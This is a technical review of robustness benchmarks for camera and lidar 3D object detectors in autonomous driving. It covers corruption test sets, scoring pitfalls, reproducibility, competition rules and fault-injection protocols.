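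| TransFusion | Both | 66.38 | 58.73 | 11.5% | 9.01, motion compensation |
| FUTR3D | Both | 64.17 | 56.99 | 11.2% | 26.32, lost field of view |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.28 | 49.81 | 16.0% | 11.02, motion compensation |
| SSN | Lidar | 46.65 | 40.37 | 13.5% | 10.39, motion compensation |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.69 | 23.42 | 15.4% | 3.85, motion compensation |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.65 | 22.79 | 45.3% | 5.73, snow |
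| DETR3D | Camera | 34.71 | 18.60 | 46.4% | 5.08, snow |
| PGD | Camera | 23.19 | 10.68 | 53.9% | 2.30, snow |
| FCOS3D | Camera | 23.86 | 10.26 | 57.0% | 2.01, snow |

TransFusion scores higher than FUTR3D on average, but its worst-case score is about a third of FUTR3D's. Both scores matter when choosing between them for a car.

### How a weak model can look robust

PointPillars has a smaller relative drop than CenterPoint. In fog, for example, it retains 88% of its mAP and CenterPoint retains 74%, so PointPillars is the more robust model by that measure. But CenterPoint is more accurate in every condition of the fog test, since it scores 43.78 in fog and PointPillars scores 27.69 even in clear air.

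A likely reason is that a weak detector finds mostly the easy objects, which are close, unobstructed and covered in lidar points, and these are the last to disappear in fog. A strong detector also finds marginal objects, which are lost more easily. Corruption error (CE) avoids this problem. With CenterPoint as the baseline, PointPillars has a CE of 164% in snow, even though snow barely lowers its accuracy, and BEVFusion has a CE of 84%.

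Relative scores become meaningless when clean accuracy is close to zero. The camera-only model SMOKE has an AP of 0.25 for cyclists on clean KITTI data, 0.30 in fog and 0.40 in strong sunlight. Its relative score in sunlight is therefore 160%, although it detects almost no cyclists in any of these conditions. Benchmarks should report the clean score beside each relative score.

### What the 2023 results showed

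Dong and colleagues tested 24 trained detectors: 11 on KITTI-C, 10 on nuScenes-C and 3 on Waymo-C. Several designs appear on more than one dataset, so the 24 detectors cover 19 different designs.

The first finding from nuScenes-C and KITTI-C was that robustness tracks clean accuracy. On nuScenes-C, the six models that use lidar rank in the same order on clean and corrupted data. On KITTI-C, a few models swap places. For example, the fusion model Focals Conv leads on clean data with 85.88, but the lidar-only PV-RCNN leads on corrupted data with 72.59.

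Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because corrupted accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share retained. Among those six nuScenes models, the share retained varies only from 84% to 89%, while clean mAP varies from 28 to 68, so clean mAP was bound to determine the order. The finding is still useful to an engineer who wants the detector with the most accuracy left in bad conditions, but it is much weaker as evidence that accurate models resist corruption better.

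The second finding was that motion corruptions do the most harm. They cut the mAP of lidar-only models on nuScenes-C by more than 50% and that of fusion models by about 30%. For lidar-only models, the motion group contains just two corruptions, and one causes most of the loss. Motion compensation, which adds errors to the car's recorded position and heading, lowers CenterPoint's mAP from 59.28 to 11.02, while fast-moving objects lower it only to 44.30.

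The settings help to explain this. The noise added to the rotation matrix has a standard deviation of 0.02 at level 1 and 0.10 at level 5, which shifts a point 50 metres away by roughly 1 to 5 metres. The loosest matching limit in nuScenes is 4 metres. Motion errors of this size can hurt performance without being common on the road, and the ranking of corruption types depends on how common they are.

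Third, camera-only models were the least robust. On nuScenes-C they lost 45% to 57% of their mAP, against 11% to 16% for lidar-only and fusion models. These averages are not quite comparable, because they cover 12 corruptions for camera-only models, 21 for lidar-only models and 27 for fusion models. Eight corruptions affect all three kinds: the four weather effects, moving objects, shear, scaling and rotation. On those eight, the camera-only BEVFormer still loses the most, at 39%, against 14% for the lidar-only CenterPoint and 11% for the fusion model BEVFusion, though the camera and lidar versions of the weather effects are not matched in strength.

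Fusion models differed in which sensor they depended on, with FUTR3D relying more on camera images and TransFusion more on lidar. FUTR3D lost 12.9% on average under the three kinds of image noise, while TransFusion lost only 2.5%. Under motion compensation, which distorts the lidar data, FUTR3D kept an mAP of 31.87, while TransFusion kept only 9.01.

In snow and rain, every model on KITTI-C lost more than 35% of its AP on cars of moderate difficulty, whereas most nuScenes models with lidar were barely affected. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on rainy scenes made the nuScenes models more robust. That may be right, but the lidars and snow simulators also differ between the two benchmarks. Retraining one nuScenes model without the rainy scenes would be a fairly easy way to test this explanation.

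### Newer scores on the same test sets

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reports the highest recent scores. It presents RoboDistill, a fusion detector that takes its image features from the large segmentation model SAM. On cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI-C, RoboDistill scores 85.50 in snow, 86.81 in rain and 85.82 in fog, compared with 88.11 on clean data. Focals Conv, the older model it builds on, scored 34.77 in snow, 41.30 in rain and 44.55 in fog.

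However, RoboDistill's developers pretrained its image model to restore clean pictures from ones corrupted with the benchmark's own corruption types. With ordinary SAM instead, the rain score is 56.76, so about two thirds of the improvement over Focals Conv in rain depends on this pretraining. It matters less on nuScenes-C, where it raises the rain score from 66.21 to 68.77. Of three generic augmentation methods tested in 2023, the best raised SECOND's average on KITTI-C by only 0.84 points, and all three lowered PV-RCNN's by at least 4.68. Knowing the corruptions in advance evidently helps far more. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* trains only on clean nuScenes data, so its results are a better guide to performance under corruptions nobody anticipated.

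One row of the RoboDistill results also needs checking because it lists motion-compensation scores for KITTI-C, which does not officially include that corruption. For all three versions of the model, those scores are identical to the nuScenes-C scores.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to existing fusion models. BEVFusion's reported mAP in nuScenes-C fog is 67.9 with the module and 54.1 without it. The 54.1 is the 2023 nuScenes-C result, as are nearly all the figures for the ten older models in the same table, so the gain may partly reflect differences between the two teams' versions of BEVFusion. One older figure has changed. DETR3D scores 41.6 in sunlight in the new table, but the 2023 study gave it 34.66 in sunlight and only 34.71 on clean data.

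The same paper has the best evidence against relying on clean accuracy. It tests six fusion models on eight corruptions of its own at the highest severity. SparseFusion and CMT have almost the same clean mAP, 70.5 and 70.1. With most of the lidar's beams removed, SparseFusion falls to 5.2 and CMT to 32.6. When the lidar loses distant points instead, SparseFusion scores 68.2 and CMT 58.5. MoME has the best clean score of the six, 72.1, and the worst scores in low light and with rain on the lens.

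So the first finding from 2023 holds across models of very different quality but not among good ones, where a buyer would need it. The finding about motion is better supported. RoboDistill loses at most 3% to any weather effect on KITTI-C but 40% to moving objects, and on nuScenes-C its worst results are still for lost field of view and motion compensation. A camera-only version of RoboDistill loses 4% in nuScenes-C snow, where BEVFormer lost 86%. The RoboDistill version had trained on simulated snow, so the weakness of camera-only models is partly due to training, but this result doesn't show how they cope with corruptions they haven't trained on.

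### How the set of corruptions changes the ranking

Dong and colleagues warn that AP_cor is not directly comparable between kinds of model, because each kind is tested on a different set of corruptions. On KITTI-C, for example, SECOND, which uses only lidar, is tested on 19 corruptions, while Focals Conv, which also uses the camera, is tested on 24.

| Corruptions included in the average | SECOND | Focals Conv |
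|---|---|---|
| Each model's own set (19 and 24) | 81.40 | 81.05 |
| The same without spatial misalignment (19 and 23) | 81.40 | 82.35 |
| Only the 19 that both models face | 81.40 | 80.62 |
| All 24, with SECOND unaffected by the other five | 83.31 | 81.05 |

SECOND leads in the first row. Focals Conv scores only 51.21 under spatial misalignment between camera and lidar, so leaving out that corruption raises its average by 1.3 points and puts it ahead. The sets also differ in whether they include three kinds of image noise and motion blur. These barely affect Focals Conv, which averages 90.54 on them, so leaving them out lowers its average and puts it behind SECOND again.

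The last row shows another option. Image noise and camera misalignment cannot harm a model that has no camera, so SECOND could reasonably receive its clean score of 90.53 on all five of these corruptions. This is arguably the right rule for choosing a detector for a car, since immunity to camera faults is an advantage. The 19 shared corruptions are better for comparing how well two networks handle the same damaged data.

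These gaps are about a point, and repeat training runs may well move scores by a similar amount. The difficulty grade also matters. On cars graded moderate, Focals Conv leads on the 19 shared corruptions by 71.34 to 70.45. A benchmark therefore has to fix and disclose its set of corruptions before anyone ranks models on it. Otherwise an author can pick the set after seeing the results, or inherit a favourable one without noticing.

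Several test sets share the name KITTI-C, so the name alone is not enough to interpret a score. The one in *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization* (2025) has 13 image corruptions and no lidar data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses the KITTI-C of Dong and colleagues, but its main clean score averages the three difficulty grades, while its main corrupted score covers only moderate objects. For the lidar-only model 3DSSD, the clean average is 83.11 and the clean moderate score is 80.03. Comparing the two headline measures would therefore show a 3.7% drop even without any weather corruption.

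Derived scores can also contain arithmetic errors. Dong and colleagues report in their text that PointRCNN has a relative drop of 13.61%, which would place it among the most robust lidar-only models. The scores in their table, 80.57 on clean data and 67.74 on corrupted data, give a drop of 15.92%.

### What averages hide about pedestrians

Most KITTI-C papers report results only for cars. For SECOND on easy cars, snow is worse than fog, reducing AP from 90.53 to 73.05, compared with 85.58 in fog. For pedestrians, which Dong and colleagues report at moderate difficulty, fog is worse, reducing AP from 51.14 to 3.10, compared with 49.68 in snow. Difficulty grade does not explain the reversal, because snow is also worse than fog for moderate cars, with AP at 52.34 in snow and 74.10 in fog.

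The overall average barely reflects the collapse. SECOND misses nearly every pedestrian in fog, but it still averages 38.58 on pedestrians over its 19 corruptions. That is only about two and a half points below the 41.11 it would average if fog had done no harm.

The other three lidar-only models with pedestrian results score even lower in fog, with PointPillars at 0.05, PointRCNN at 0.14 and PV-RCNN at 0.67. All three score above 51 on clean data. Fog also lowers cyclist scores, and SECOND's falls from 66.74 to 10.91.

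Fog alone can't plausibly explain scores this low. Each score is an average over five severity levels, and AP cannot be negative, so PointPillars scored at most 0.25 at the lightest level. That level is a thin haze with visibility of about 600 metres, which should not hide almost every pedestrian. A problem with the fog simulator, its settings or the way the data reached the detectors is more likely, but Dong and colleagues don't discuss the result, and no cause has been established.

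Missing points are probably not the explanation. Deleting up to 30% of the scan at random leaves SECOND's pedestrian AP at 50.67, and the fog simulator of Hahner and colleagues treats points on pedestrians and cars the same way. The false fog points near the sensor may form small clumps that detectors misclassify as people, which would sharply reduce precision. The cause could also be the simulator's change to every point's intensity, especially if the data used a different intensity scale from the one the simulator was designed for. Running level 1 once with only the intensity change and once with only the moved points would separate these two effects.

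The snow result is also unexplained. On KITTI-C, lidar snow and lidar rain come from the same simulator with the same five rates, and SECOND scores almost the same under snow and rain, with 49.68 and 50.34 for pedestrians and 52.34 and 52.55 for cars at moderate difficulty. Car scores may fall more because KITTI requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, or because more of the labelled cars are far away.

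The settings of the moving-object corruption explain why SECOND's pedestrian AP falls to 3.57 under it. The program cuts each object into three parts, then shifts one part by 0.2 to 0.6 metres and another by half as much. A car 4 metres long remains recognisable after that, but a pedestrian is only about 0.6 metres deep, so the largest shift is about equal to the pedestrian's full depth.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

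Reporting each class separately still gives every object in a class the same weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. It proposes checking whether a collision is physically possible, then grading the error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of it.

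*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each matched box using geometry alone. The score, USC, is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of the real object's outline, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The second compares the real and predicted distances to the object's nearest point and visible corners, and falls below 1 if the prediction puts them too far away. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the distance ratio, but only the smaller fits the paper's description.) If a truck's rear is 20 metres straight ahead, a box of the right size placed 1 metre too close gets a USC of 1. The same box placed 1 metre too far away covers about 91% of the outline and has a distance ratio of 0.95, so its USC is about 0.86. Overlap and centre distance would rate both boxes the same, although only the second error could lead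 to a crash.

NDS-USC is the average of NDS and the mean USC over objects and classes. In an earlier closed-loop simulation study, collision rate had a correlation of 0.70 with mAP, 0.81 with NDS and 0.93 with NDS-USC. This result is promising, but it comes from simulation and from the group that developed the metric. A detector could earn full marks on USC alone by drawing every box too large and too near, which would make the car brake for empty road. Including NDS limits this problem because NDS penalises errors in size and position.

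A more direct approach is to measure how detection errors affect a planner. Hoss and colleagues describe one such measure, the planning KL divergence (PKL), which uses a planner trained to imitate the human driver in the recordings. The planner runs once on the true object list and once on the detector's list, and PKL measures how much its predictions for the car's path differ. PKL matched human intuition about which errors are dangerous better than NDS did. The main objection is that the score depends on the planner used. A different planner may ignore an error that this one reacts to, and if a safety measure relied on the manufacturer's own software, it would have to be recomputed after every update.

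Perception can be scored using formal driving rules instead of a specific planner. The scores can then be reused across vehicles, provided that the vehicles follow the rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines which situations count as dangerous, so a tester can look for cases where the detector's list of objects makes a dangerous situation appear safe, or the reverse. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses RSS to mark the zones in which an undetected object could lead to a collision, and takes detection time into account. *EPSM* (2025) combines object errors with lane-detection errors. Both papers state that their metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

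The more weight these scores put on the few objects that could cause a crash, the fewer objects determine the result, so all of them need more data than AP to separate two models reliably. On recorded data, they also cannot show whether the vehicle would have recovered a moment later by replanning. It seems sensible to publish them alongside per-class AP and to release the raw detections so that others can apply different weights.

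*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* leaves testing in adverse conditions for future work. Without such tests, a 10% lower score in fog could mean that a detector missed some parked cars at the edge of its range or a cyclist directly ahead.

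## Whether benchmark results can be repeated

Some of the rankings above depend on gaps of a point or less, which mean little unless another team can reproduce them. Reproducing a result can mean running the same trained model on the same corrupted data, which should give the same number. It can also mean retraining the model, which gives a slightly different number each time, and checking whether the ranking holds. The evidence comes from papers that repeated their own runs, papers that re-ran older models, and two public competitions.

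### What a second team needs

| What has to match | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Corrupted files, or the code that generates them | Two teams test different snow under one name |
| Random seed of the corruption | The code deletes different points or shifts different frames |
| Library versions | "Level 3" fog changes when an image library changes its presets |
| Model checkpoint (the saved weights) | Two trained copies of one design can differ by more than a point |
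| Preprocessing | The detector receives lidar intensities on the wrong scale |
| Evaluator | AP changes with the matching rule, recall levels and difficulty grade |
| Hardware | Rounding differs and a few borderline detections flip |

A benchmark can publish its corrupted files or only the code that makes them. If it publishes the files, everyone tests on data made with the same random seed and library versions. But the files are so large that they are hard to host and download. KITTI-C is 120 times the size of KITTI's validation set and takes up more than 750 GB, and nuScenes-C and Waymo-C are much bigger. Published files also preserve any mistake in the simulator and contain only one random draw of each corruption.

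Generator code is small and works on new recordings. Michaelis and colleagues released their image corruptions as an installable Python package that accepts pictures of any size. But every user has to match the seeds and library versions to reproduce the same data. Checksums solve most of this problem. *Detectable by Design* (2026), a paper on finding distinctive points on 3D shapes, summarises each of its data splits in a single hash computed from the hashes of all the files. A team that regenerates a corrupted dataset could compare its hash with a published one to check whether the data are exactly the same, without downloading 750 GB.

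The random draw has only a small effect on benchmark results. *NCGR* (2026) tested one trained camera model four times with different random errors in the cameras' angles and positions, up to 15 degrees and 10 centimetres on each axis. The model's mAP ranged from 25.4 to 25.9 when the perturbations were dynamic, and the widest range on any of four measures was 0.69 points. These differences are small compared with the effect of most corruptions, but they are enough to reverse a half-point lead.

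Hardware matters even less. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. In *Detectable by Design*, the model's outputs differed by less than 0.0003 between two runs with identical seeds. This small difference still occasionally flipped a decision in non-maximum suppression, the step that keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring candidates. On a second machine, no score in the paper's tables moved by more than 0.24 points. The variation came partly from a voxel encoder, a component that many lidar detectors also use.

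### One name, different tests

The way corruptions are generated can matter far more than any of these. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* re-ran older models under weather settings that it attributes to nuScenes-C. The next table compares its snow scores, averaged over the five severity levels, with the original 2023 results.

| Model | Sensors | Clean mAP, 2023 / 2026 | Snow mAP, 2023 | Snow mAP, 2026 |
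|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 / 56.3 | 55.9 | 27.9 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 / 66.8 | 63.3 | 28.5 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 / 66.9 | 62.8 | 28.8 |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 / 34.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The clean scores agree to within about 3 points, and DETR3D, which has no lidar, does equally badly in both versions of the snow. The difference must therefore come mainly from the simulated lidar data. The 2023 version used a physical simulator, whereas the 2026 version deleted points at random, jittered the coordinates and added false points. In the 2026 version, snow was the most damaging of the five weather types for all four models.

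Individual scores can also differ between papers for no visible reason. The sensor-failure set nuScenes-R includes a test that removes the lidar points from half of the objects. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* reports 41.1 mAP for the fusion model SparseFusion on this test, while *Repair Before You Fuse* reports 65.2. The two papers agree to within 2 points on the other SparseFusion scores they share, and on the scores of TransFusion, UniTR and CMT on this test. They therefore seem to have used the same model and test, and one of the two SparseFusion scores is probably wrong.

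*Repair Before You Fuse* does not rely on such figures. It adds small correction modules to a frozen detector and compares each result with its own re-run of the unmodified detector, using the same checkpoint, evaluator, samples and corruption draw. On KITTI-C, the modules raise the average of the fusion model Focals Conv from 73.65 to 77.01. Both versions were tested with the same snow, so a difference in how the snow was simulated can't explain that gain.

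The re-run also closely reproduced the 2023 benchmark's scores for Focals Conv. The model scored 85.88 on clean data in 2023 and 85.92 in the re-run, 34.77 and 34.56 in snow, 41.30 and 41.99 in rain, and 44.55 and 45.08 in fog. Two teams working three years apart can evidently get within 0.7 points of each other when they use the same recipe.

One result from the same paper looks odd, though. Its re-run of the fusion model MoME scores 10.82 mAP under lidar crosstalk at the second of five levels, down from 71.19 on clean data. The published fusion models listed with it all score above 67 under crosstalk. Either MoME is unusually sensitive to a few displaced points, or the re-run used harsher crosstalk. The comparison with and without the modules is still fair, but crosstalk alone accounts for about a quarter of the modules' average gain on nuScenes-C.

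### When a one-point lead is noise

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *EviScope* (2026), a paper on long-range 3D detection, trained the same baseline seven times with different seeds. The scores spanned 1.51 NDS, with a standard deviation of 0.67. With an added module, the scores from seven runs spanned 3.70 NDS, with a standard deviation of 1.39.

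A one-point NDS lead between single runs is weak evidence that one model is better. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.67, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.67 = 0.95. Two runs of the same model will then differ by at least one point about 29% of the time, and by more than 1.96 × 0.95 = 1.86 points 5% of the time. According to *EviScope*, the two best published entries on its benchmark are 1.0 NDS apart, and every published entry is a single run.

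Averaging n runs of each model divides the 1.86 by √n, so four runs of each reduce it to 0.93, just enough to resolve a one-point difference. Smaller effects need many more runs. In *EviScope*, the module gained an average of 0.31 NDS over seven pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.96 between pairs. The paper estimates that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require about 80 pairs, which would take roughly 1,200 GPU-days.

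Other measurements suggest less noise. *TREND* (2024) trained lidar detectors five times each on a fifth of the labelled data in ONCE, another driving dataset. *LUMA* (2026) repeated segmentation runs on the Cityscapes street scenes, and *Order Matters* (2026) repeated detection runs on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The last column below shows the result of the same formula for each.

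| Measurement | Runs | Standard deviation | Gap that two single runs exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EviScope* baseline, NDS | 7 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| *EviScope* with module, NDS | 7 | 1.39 | 3.9 |
| *TREND*, training from scratch, mAP | 5 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| *TREND*, training from scratch, pedestrians only | 5 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| *LUMA*, Cityscapes segmentation, mean overlap | 3 per model | 0.11 | 0.3 |
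| *Order Matters*, COCO, AP | 3 per model | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

So there is no universal threshold for a meaningful lead. A one-point lead would be meaningful in mAP for the detector in *TREND*, but not on pedestrians. The standard deviations are also rough estimates. With seven runs, an observed standard deviation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 1.5, and an estimate from three runs is much less precise.

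*LUMA* argues that single runs are enough for its conclusions because they rely on differences of several points. This is a good rule for robustness results too. One training run of BEVFormer is enough to show that simulated snow hurts its performance. Repeat runs matter for ranking good models against each other, which is what a buyer would most want a benchmark for.

All the figures in the table are for ordinary test data. Scores on corrupted data may well vary more between training runs, since training does little to constrain how a model behaves on data unlike its training set. *EviScope* re-scored one pair of trained models on thinned-out radar data and found that the gap between them stayed between 0.55 and 0.70 mAP however many returns it removed. This shows that those two models behave steadily, but a single pair is little evidence of what another seed would produce.

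The choice of scenes adds uncertainty that more training runs cannot remove. In *EviScope*, the score is 38.1 NDS on highway frames but 22 to 25 on city and terminal frames. If a test set contained only city frames, replacing a tenth of them with highway frames would raise the average by very roughly 1.5 points, with no change to the model. The nuScenes validation frames come from only 150 scenes, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same cars. Resampling whole scenes would therefore give a more realistic margin of error than resampling single frames, which would make it look too small.

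### Training on the test corruptions

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues specified that nobody should train on their 15 test corruptions, which are meant to measure robustness against "previously unseen" damage. They based this rule on earlier findings in image classification that training on one kind of distortion does little for the others. A model trained on the test corruptions could therefore score well and still fail on other kinds of damage. For tuning, they provide four separate corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The two sets still overlap somewhat, since Gaussian blur looks a lot like the defocus blur in the test set.

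Training on the test condition can change a score substantially. The detector in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* is trained on complete data in half of its samples and on data missing one sensor in the rest. When the missing sensor is always the camera, the detector scores 5.2 mAP in the test without lidar. When the losses are split evenly between camera and lidar, the same architecture scores 32.8. Similarly, if training removes only the lidar, the score without cameras falls from 63.6 to 34.8.

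*Repair Before You Fuse* also trains its correction modules on corrupted data, including a mix of 12 families of image corruption at levels 1 to 3. The camera module alone adds 16 to 20 points in snow, rain and fog but only 0.3 points for moving objects. It is unclear how much of the weather gain depends on overlap between the training mix and the test.

The obvious reply is that this is just good engineering. Lidars do lose beams and cameras do go dark, and a manufacturer that knew this and left it out of the training data would be negligent. I think the reply is right, as far as it goes. Nobody objects when a detector trains on real rain before driving in it. (Such training is not free, however. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, training an ordinary BEVFusion with sensor dropout raised its score without lidar from 0 to 12.1, but its clean score fell from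 66.9 to 56.1.)

Stating what each score is evidence for would resolve most of the dispute. If a model has never trained on anything like the tested corruptions, its score is evidence of how it handles damage its developers did not foresee. Otherwise, the score is evidence that the model can handle those particular conditions as the benchmark's simulator renders them. A manufacturer whose operational design domain includes fog needs evidence about fog and should train for it, but it can't then cite the same score as evidence that the car will cope with unforeseen faults. A leaderboard that mixes models trained on similar corruptions with models that weren't ranks them on preparation as well as robustness.

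### Tuning on public data

A team can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by using the score to choose among many changes. Suppose a team tries ten changes to its detector that have no effect and keeps the one with the highest score. With a standard deviation of 0.67 NDS between runs, the best of ten will on average score 1.54 × 0.67 = 1.0 NDS above the mean, and the team will report this in good faith as a one-point improvement.

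Corruption benchmarks are vulnerable to overfitting to the test data in two ways. Researchers have tuned detectors for years on the public validation splits behind KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so their choices already suit the streets and objects in those splits before anyone adds fog. The benchmark of Michaelis and colleagues also accepts results that researchers compute and submit themselves, so only their own restraint limits how often they evaluate on the test data before submitting.

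The usual remedy is a hidden test set. The organisers keep the labels, participants upload their predictions, and a server returns a score. This prevents training on the test labels, and a limit on uploads slows down tuning. Participants still need the corrupted inputs to make predictions, so they can usually see what the corruptions are. The organisers also can't determine from predictions alone how a team trained its model.

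### Lessons from RoboDrive and RoboSense

*The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with 140 registered teams and nearly a thousand submissions. It had five tracks and used 18 camera corruptions and three lidar failures: missing points, missing beams and a narrowed field of view. In the camera-only detection track, the winner scored 52.1 NDS and the BEVFormer baseline scored 22.8.

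The organisers banned training on corruptions similar to those in the test, but "similar" is hard to define. One team chose its augmentation methods to avoid overlap. The winners of the map segmentation track varied the hue, saturation and brightness of their training images, although brightness was one of the tested corruptions. In the camera-lidar track, all three winning teams trained on simulated sensor failures, and two of them masked parts of the images and thinned out the lidar data. This seems to conflict with the ban, because the test also removed lidar points and beams. Such a rule needs a list of forbidden operations and a way to inspect the training code.

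The winner of the occupancy track, where models predict which parts of the space around the car are filled, exploited another gap. It played video backwards so that the model could use future frames. This is fine for labelling recordings offline, but a car cannot use future frames while driving. The team scored 22.3 and the runner-up 10.3, and some of that margin presumably came from using future frames.

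Kong and colleagues report two different scores for each baseline. BEVFormer, for example, has 31.24 NDS where they introduce it and 22.8 on the final leaderboard, and the baselines of the other four tracks differ in the same way. The most likely explanation is that the competition's two phases used different test data. If so, changing the test set changed the same model's score by 8 points, more than four times the gap between first and second place. They also describe the rise from 22.8 to 52.1 as a 56% relative improvement, but the correct figure is 129%, because the increase should be divided by the old score, not the new one.

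*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor competition had 143 teams and moved its final phase to hidden test sets. Rankings changed between phases. In the track where models answer questions about driving scenes, the team UCAS-CSU beat TQL by 2.7 points in the first phase and lost to it by 3.7 in the second. The first phase counted for 20% of the final score, which was enough to put UCAS-CSU in second place ahead of AutoRobots, even though AutoRobots scored higher on the hidden test, 58.35 to 56.75.

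In the sensor-placement track, which tests lidar detectors with the sensors mounted in new positions, the ranking depends on whether a tie-break is applied. Kong and colleagues state in the text that NDS decides between teams whose mAP is within 0.01 of each other, but in the caption of the results table they state that only mAP counts. The teams in fourth, fifth and sixth place had mAPs of 0.726, 0.724 and 0.721, and NDS values of 0.651, 0.655 and 0.656. Under the rule in the text, their order reverses, and the sixth-placed team replaces the fourth-placed team among the five winners. In another track, second and third place were 0.05 points apart, and some scores in *Detectable by Design* changed by more than that when run on a different computer.

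A competition shows which submission did best on its test set, but not whether the winning method would win again after retraining. Neither competition's leaderboard gives a margin of error.

### How MLPerf Automotive checks submissions

MLPerf Automotive, a benchmark for car computers from the industry consortium MLCommons, is an example of stricter rules. It measures how fast a chip runs a given model, not how good the model is. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* page, carmakers are meant to use the results when they request information and quotations from suppliers. Submitters therefore have strong reasons to look for loopholes.

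*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same reference model on the same data, using the organisers' load generator and accuracy script. Submitters may lower the model's numerical precision after training, but may not retrain it, even to compensate for the lower precision. They also may not store results for reuse or use preprocessing that exploits knowledge of the benchmark. Each submission needs a speed run, a separate accuracy run, and tests that check whether the submitter followed the rules. In the open division, teams may retrain the model or use a different one.

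This split would suit robustness benchmarks. A closed division could exclude training on the tested corruptions and an open one could allow it, so that readers could tell which claim each score supports. The rules would be harder to enforce than in a speed test, which can require every entrant to use the same model, because a robustness test has to let models differ. The organisers would need the training code, or would have to retrain the winning models themselves.

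Shojaei and colleagues also found that dataset licences can limit who can repeat a test. Many public driving datasets have non-commercial licences, and a supplier that quotes a benchmark score in a bid may be breaching them. The group concluded that it needed explicit permission for the datasets it used: nuScenes for 3D detection and end-to-end driving, synthetic images from a simulation company for 2D detection and segmentation, and the question set MMLU for an in-car language model.

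The accuracy floor in the closed division is strict by the standards of this field. A compressed BEVFormer must keep 99% of the reference model's accuracy, and the two image models must keep 99.9%. But the check uses the supplied datasets without added corruptions, so a chip could pass with a compressed model that loses more accuracy in fog than the original does.

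## Fault-injection experiments on cameras, lidar and their alignment

The benchmarks in the previous sections mostly corrupt every frame of a recording and report the average accuracy that remains. Fault injection is an older method that comes from computer and aerospace testing. An engineer breaks one part of a working system at a chosen moment and observes what happens during and after the fault. This can show behavior that an average cannot capture, such as whether the software detects a frozen camera and how long it takes to recover.

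### What a fault-injection protocol specifies

A corruption needs a generation procedure and a severity level. A fault-injection protocol also needs a fault model, which defines exactly what goes wrong, and some reason to believe that the fault occurs in real vehicles. The protocol then specifies where in the software the fault enters, when it starts, how long it lasts, how it ends and what counts as a failure.

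Where a fault enters the system determines which parts of the vehicle's software the test exercises. An engineer has four options for simulating a frozen camera, which keeps delivering its last image.

| Entry point | What the engineer does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Holds the sensor's output before the driver software reads it | Only the sensor itself |
| Driver message | Resends the last image, with its old timestamp or a new one | Error checks inside the driver |
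| Model input | Swaps the current image for an earlier one just before the network runs | The driver and all timestamp checks |
| Object list | Holds objects at their last known positions | All of perception |

Corruption benchmarks alter the model's input directly, so a poor score may overstate the danger. In a vehicle, a timestamp check might discard a stale image and warn the rest of the system.

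A car that crashes after an injected fault might have crashed anyway, so the rule for judging the outcome also needs care. Ceccarelli and Secci modelled RGB camera failures and injected them into a camera-only driving system to look for safety violations. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that Ceccarelli and Secci did not check whether the same violations occurred without the fault, and that the system had no lidar to compensate for the camera. In their own experiments, Tian, Ding and colleagues count a violation only if the faulty run breaks a safety rule and the same scenario without the fault does not.

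### A camera that freezes for half a second

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that a failed connection or a shortage of cable bandwidth can, in rare cases, freeze one sensor's data for over a minute. A half-second freeze is therefore mild. The values below are illustrative and assume a car with the nuScenes sensors travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h).

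| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Fault model | The front camera repeats its last image, while the lidar and the other five cameras work normally |
| Entry point | Driver message, once with the old timestamp and once with a new one |
| Onset | 0.1 seconds before a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| Duration | Six images, or half a second at 12 images a second |
| Recovery | The seventh image is live, and the run continues for five seconds |
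| Reference | The same run without the fault |
| Failure | The pedestrian enters the object list over 0.2 seconds later than in the reference run, or the two lists still differ 0.3 seconds after live images return |
| Repeats | 200 pairs of runs with different scenes and onsets |

The onset of the freeze matters. The car travels 7.5 metres while the image is frozen. If a person stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path when the freeze begins, the frozen image shows them 5.7 degrees off centre. By the end of the freeze, the lidar places them at 7.6 degrees, a difference of almost 2 degrees.

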